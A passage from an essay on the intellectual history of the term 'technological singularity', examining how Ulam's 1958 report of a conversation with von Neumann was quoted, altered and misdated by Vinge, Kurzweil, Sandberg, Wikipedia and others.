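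In 2008, after Orban suggested that von Neumann and Ulam had developed the concept in the 1940s, Vinge applied the argument to von Neumann. He did not dispute the date, but said that without something smarter than humans, von Neumann's vision of progress too fast for people to understand "probably isn't going to happen". This goes further than calling the two ideas different, since it makes von Neumann's depend on Vinge's. But Vinge's argument works only if von Neumann meant endless acceleration. Von Neumann's *Fortune* essay better supports another reading, that he meant a crisis of weapons and crowding on a finite planet, which would not require superhuman intelligence.

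Vinge kept to his position when he returned to the subject. In 2003 he commented on the 1993 essay for a later reprint of *Technological Singularity*. He added that programmers might never learn to organize powerful hardware into a superhuman mind, which was a stronger argument against his own prediction, but he left the passage on von Neumann unchanged. In the *Locus* interview he said that von Neumann's notion was "not quite the same thing". Both men thought the situation would become unknowable, but Vinge thought the fundamental reason was that technology "creates something that is smarter than human".

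In his slides for a September 2005 conference, Vinge (2005) explained the name without mentioning Ulam. He cited mathematics, where a singularity is a place where "some regularity property is lost" and nothing need become infinite, and physics, where it is a place where the rules change. He cited Ulam's essay further down, in a list of radical changes with which one might compare the Singularity. The list also includes fire, agriculture, the printing press and the beginnings of life, and Vinge marked the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom as perhaps the closest analogy. His references include a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on a finite-time singularity in world population, a successor to von Foerster's idea. Vinge noted that they had come upon "strangeness in the near future, but from a very different direction".

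## How Kurzweil and others made von Neumann the founder, 2005 to 2026

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of text- and speech-recognition systems, brought the singularity to a wide audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defined it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Vinge had made greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the event. Kurzweil also expected such intelligence and called it the singularity's most important implication, but his definition depends on the pace of change, which makes it much easier to include von Neumann.

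### The quotation in *The Singularity Is Near*

Kurzweil quotes the sentence early in the book's first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library published as *The Six Epochs* (2005). He writes that in the 1950s von Neumann "was quoted as saying" that the "ever-accelerating progress of technology" seemed to be approaching an essential singularity. He leaves out Ulam's opening words, "One conversation centered on", and so presents a topic of conversation as von Neumann's assertion. He also replaces "and changes in the mode of human life, which" with an ellipsis.

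The second cut leaves technology as the only thing approaching the singularity. This suits a book full of graphs, since a mode of life can't be plotted the way computer speed can. Kurzweil does mark the cut, and in his endnote he describes the words as von Neumann's "paraphrased by Stanislaw Ulam", which is more accurate than the chapter. In the same endnote, he dates von Neumann's building of the MANIAC computer to the late 1930s, about a decade too early.

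According to Kurzweil, von Neumann makes two observations here, acceleration and singularity. He takes acceleration to mean that progress is exponential, repeatedly multiplying by a constant rather than adding a constant. He takes singularity to mean that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable at first and turns explosive after "the knee of the curve".

Ulam's sentence contains neither idea. "Ever accelerating" rules out steady growth but doesn't specify which accelerating curve he meant. A quantity that grows as t² accelerates forever, yet its percentage growth rate falls toward zero. Hyperbolic growth also accelerates, and unlike exponential growth it reaches a singularity at a finite date. Anyone who read the sentence as literal mathematics would therefore have to reject Kurzweil's curve.

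The knee is a problem too, because its position depends on how many years the graph covers. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a ten-year graph it reaches 1,024, and the line looks nearly flat for the first six or seven years. On a twenty-year graph it reaches about a million, and the whole first decade, including the years that looked steep before, lies within the bottom thousandth of the graph's height. Kurzweil partly allows for this by defining the knee as the point when people begin to notice the trend.

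Kurzweil seems not to have realized how close one of his illustrations is to von Neumann's argument. The owner of a lake goes on vacation when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of it. After seven doublings, which multiply the pads by 128, he returns to find the lake covered and his fish dead. Kurzweil uses the story only to show how exponential growth takes people by surprise. But the fish die because the lake is finite, much as von Neumann argued in *Fortune* that industrial civilization was running out of room on a finite Earth.

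### A break in appearance

Later in the chapter, Kurzweil explains the word "singularity" with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, and then with black holes. He calls von Neumann's statement "the first reference to the Singularity" as an event that could rupture human history, and continues his account with Good, Vinge, Moravec and his own books of 1989 and 1999. He doesn't explain the word "essential", and 1/x is the wrong example for it because its singularity is a pole. He also leaves out Vinge's remark, in a 1993 essay, that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, although he quotes another passage from that essay just before this history.

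The example doesn't fit Kurzweil's forecast either. He writes that growth rates will "remain finite" and that mathematically there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture". In the book's appendix he considers the equation dW/dt = W², where W is the amount of knowledge, which he notes produces a singularity. But he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and thinks the data fit a different equation, dW/dt = W ln W.

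Substituting u for ln W gives du/dt = u, so u = e^t and W = e^(e^t) if u starts at 1. This is double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. W rises from 2.7 at t = 0 to 15 at t = 1, 1,618 at t = 2 and about 528 million at t = 3, but it is finite at every date.

Kurzweil answers that progress will look like an abrupt rupture to people with unenhanced brains, while those who merge with their technology will be able to keep up. He can cite Ulam, who wrote only that progress "gives the appearance" of approaching a singularity, a phrase Kurzweil kept. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, likewise complains that critics dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it involves a literal mathematical singularity. He quotes Johansen and Sornette's view that singularities in models are idealizations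 that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

This is a reasonable defense of the metaphor, but Ulam and Kurzweil used "appearance" for different purposes. Ulam was being cautious about whether a singularity lay ahead. Kurzweil, who was confident about what lay ahead, used the word to explain why a smooth curve would look broken.

### Kurzweil's later versions

Kurzweil returned to the sentence in his 2012 foreword to the third edition of von Neumann's *The Computer & the Brain* (1958). He lists five key ideas of the information age and gives von Neumann most of the credit for three. The last of the five is that accelerating technology will lead to "a coming singular transformation of human existence".

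In the foreword, Kurzweil restores the missing clause and calls the sentence the "first known use of the word" in the context of human history. This is easier to defend than his 2005 claim because it is about a word, not an event. It should still be limited to the mathematical sense, since "singularity" is also an ordinary word for something unique, as Kurzweil noted in 2005. But the foreword is less careful with the quotation than the old endnote. Kurzweil now writes that Ulam "quoted von Neumann as having said" the words, and he changes "gives" to "give" without marking the change.

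The foreword also connects Ulam's sentence with artificial intelligence. Kurzweil writes that von Neumann was confident that both the hardware and the software of human intelligence would eventually exist, and that he prepared his lectures for this reason. But the book itself contains no forecast that machines will overtake people, and Kurzweil made the connection between the book and Ulam's sentence himself.

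He is generous to von Neumann elsewhere in the foreword. He says that a 1935 lecture by von Neumann on the stored program influenced Turing, but von Neumann worked out that idea about ten years later. He also credits a computer completed in December 1943 with helping to win the Battle of Britain, which took place in 1940.

Kurzweil does not mention von Neumann in the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He explains "singularity" as a metaphor from mathematics and physics and says he does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He writes that he chose the metaphor because it "captures our inability to comprehend such a radical shift", which is close to Vinge's reason in 1983. For Kurzweil, the Singularity is now the point, around 2045, when people merge with AI and expand their intelligence by a factor of millions. Ulam's sentence, which does not mention intelligence,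 is a more distant ancestor of this idea than of the one in the 2005 book.

### How the citation traveled

Shared errors give some idea of how Ulam's sentence spread, because two writers are unlikely to make the same unusual mistake independently. Scholars group copies of old manuscripts in the same way. Vinge, Kurzweil and Sandberg all quote the sentence, as does Miessler in *What the Singularity Actually Means*, an undated blog post. The title on the pages of Ulam's essay is "John von Neumann, 1903-1957", but all four give a different one.

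| Text | Title given for Ulam's essay | Changes to the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, 1993 | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | hyphen in "ever-accelerating" |
| Kurzweil's first chapter, 2005 | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | the same hyphen; opening and middle cut |
| Sandberg, 2009 | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | none |
| Kurzweil's foreword, 2012 | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | opening cut; "gives" becomes "give" |
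| Miessler, undated | "Tribute to John von Neumann" | none |

Anyone working from the printed essay would have seen the real title. The later writers most likely took the reference from Vinge, directly or through someone else, but the shared title doesn't prove it, because "Tribute" is a natural description of a memorial essay and all four may depend on an earlier source. Vinge's magazine article also leaves out "part 2" of the *Bulletin* issue, which both Kurzweil and Sandberg include, so it cannot have been their only source for the citation.

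The hyphen is weaker evidence, because copy editors often add one. It does not appear in the conference version of the paper, reproduced in Vinge's *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Sandberg could therefore have copied the sentence accurately without consulting the *Bulletin*.

The "give" of 2012 appears again in a list of AI quotations that Rob Toews compiled for *Forbes*, which Smith discusses in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*. Toews's version starts at the same word as Kurzweil's and has the same altered verb, so it may well come from the foreword. But anyone who dropped the opening of Ulam's sentence would have a grammatical reason to make the verb plural.

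### The wrong date

Toews also attributed the words to von Neumann and dated them to 1958. Smith points out that von Neumann died in 1957 and that the words are Ulam's paraphrase. The mistake is common enough to appear in reference works. In EBSCO's *Technological Singularity* (2024), Richard Sheposh writes that von Neumann used the term "in 1958", the year Ulam's essay appeared.

Other writers date the conversation to the 1950s, as Kurzweil did in 2005, or to the mid-1950s. They could be right, but Ulam gave no date. Vinge may have unintentionally started this habit by introducing the sentence with the remark that "in the 1950s very few saw it". The sentence was published in that decade, but a reader could easily think Vinge was dating the conversation.

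### Coining a word or anticipating an idea

The strongest claim is that von Neumann coined the term. Wikipedia's *Technological Singularity*, in an archived copy from about 2012, credits him with coining "singularity" for technological acceleration with an unpredictable outcome, and credits Vinge with coining "technological singularity". These credits are compatible because one is for a word and the other for a phrase, but the first goes beyond what Ulam reported. The article also mentions that Kurzweil cited von Neumann's use of the term in his foreword, but this is not independent evidence because Kurzweil relied on the same sentence from Ulam.

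Editors later weakened the claim, at first saying that von Neumann was the first person to use the concept of a singularity in connection with technology. By 2026 they described him, based on Ulam's report, as "the first person known to have discussed" one in technological progress. This is about as much as the evidence allows. The quotation, however, has become less accurate, because the 2026 text omits "ever" and "the mode of" without marking the omissions.

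Most academic writers have made the more modest claim that von Neumann, or the conversation, anticipated the idea. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), credits Vinge with introducing the term and mentions Ulam's report in a note as a related use. Sandberg presents Ulam's sentence and Good's intelligence explosion as early examples of the concept. He says Vinge's 1993 essay coined the term, although Vinge had used "singularity" in print ten years earlier. In the later *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (2011), Sandberg credits the conversation to von Neumann and Ulam together, but begins his history with Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). He also writes that progress "would lead to" the singularity, whereas Ulam wrote only that it appeared to be approaching one.

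Sandberg's 2009 paper helps explain why so many people can claim von Neumann as a predecessor. He lists nine meanings of "technological singularity", including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a shift to a new form of organization, and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Ulam's sentence is vague enough to fit four of these five, and it doesn't rule out the other, an intelligence explosion, so writers who disagree with one another can all use it.

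William Poundstone (2019), in *The doomsday calculation*, reads the quotation as almost the opposite of Kurzweil's smooth curve. He says that in Ulam and von Neumann's "original sense" the singularity is the ultimate black swan, an event that no one could predict from the past, and that it "could be another name for doomsday". Poundstone also shortens the quotation, replacing "as we know them" with an ellipsis. Without those words, doomsday is a much more natural reading. His claim that the singularity is unpredictable is also hard to reconcile with the first half of Ulam's sentence, in which people can already see it approaching.

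Popular writers tend to go further. The blogger Socrates (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, says that von Neumann "quietly laid the conceptual groundwork" for the idea before Vinge and Kurzweil. That suggests later people built on his work, but Vinge said he had been using the word for about ten years before he found the obituary.

Miessler rightly observes that the end of Ulam's sentence claims much more than that technology is speeding up. He adds that von Neumann made this claim decades before anyone could have meant AI. But Turing was already describing something very like AI in 1951, when he said that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control. His statement about machines surpassing people is both earlier and clearer than anything in Ulam's sentence.

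### Why the dictionary starts with Vinge

The earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from Vinge's column of January 1983. The dictionary defines the Singularity as the point at which technological innovation "radically transforms society", especially the point at which artificial general intelligence outpaces human intelligence. Ulam's 1958 sentence fits only the broad part of this definition, while Vinge's column also fits the narrower part. A search for the first use of "singularity" therefore leads to 1958 if the word means a technological break in history, and to 1983 if it must also be tied to superhuman intelligence.

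The editors may not have left Ulam out deliberately. Volunteers send in quotations, and possibly nobody has submitted his. The entry does include Vinge's 2001 interview, in which he describes the obituary, so readers could trace it from there. Grammar doesn't explain why the two men are treated differently, because Ulam wrote of "some essential singularity" and Vinge of "a kind of singularity", and neither was yet using the word as the name of a particular event.

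By 2026 people were using "singularity" to describe the present. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, announced that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January of that year. In July Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", but described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Altman's description includes the acceleration in Ulam's sentence but not the point beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.
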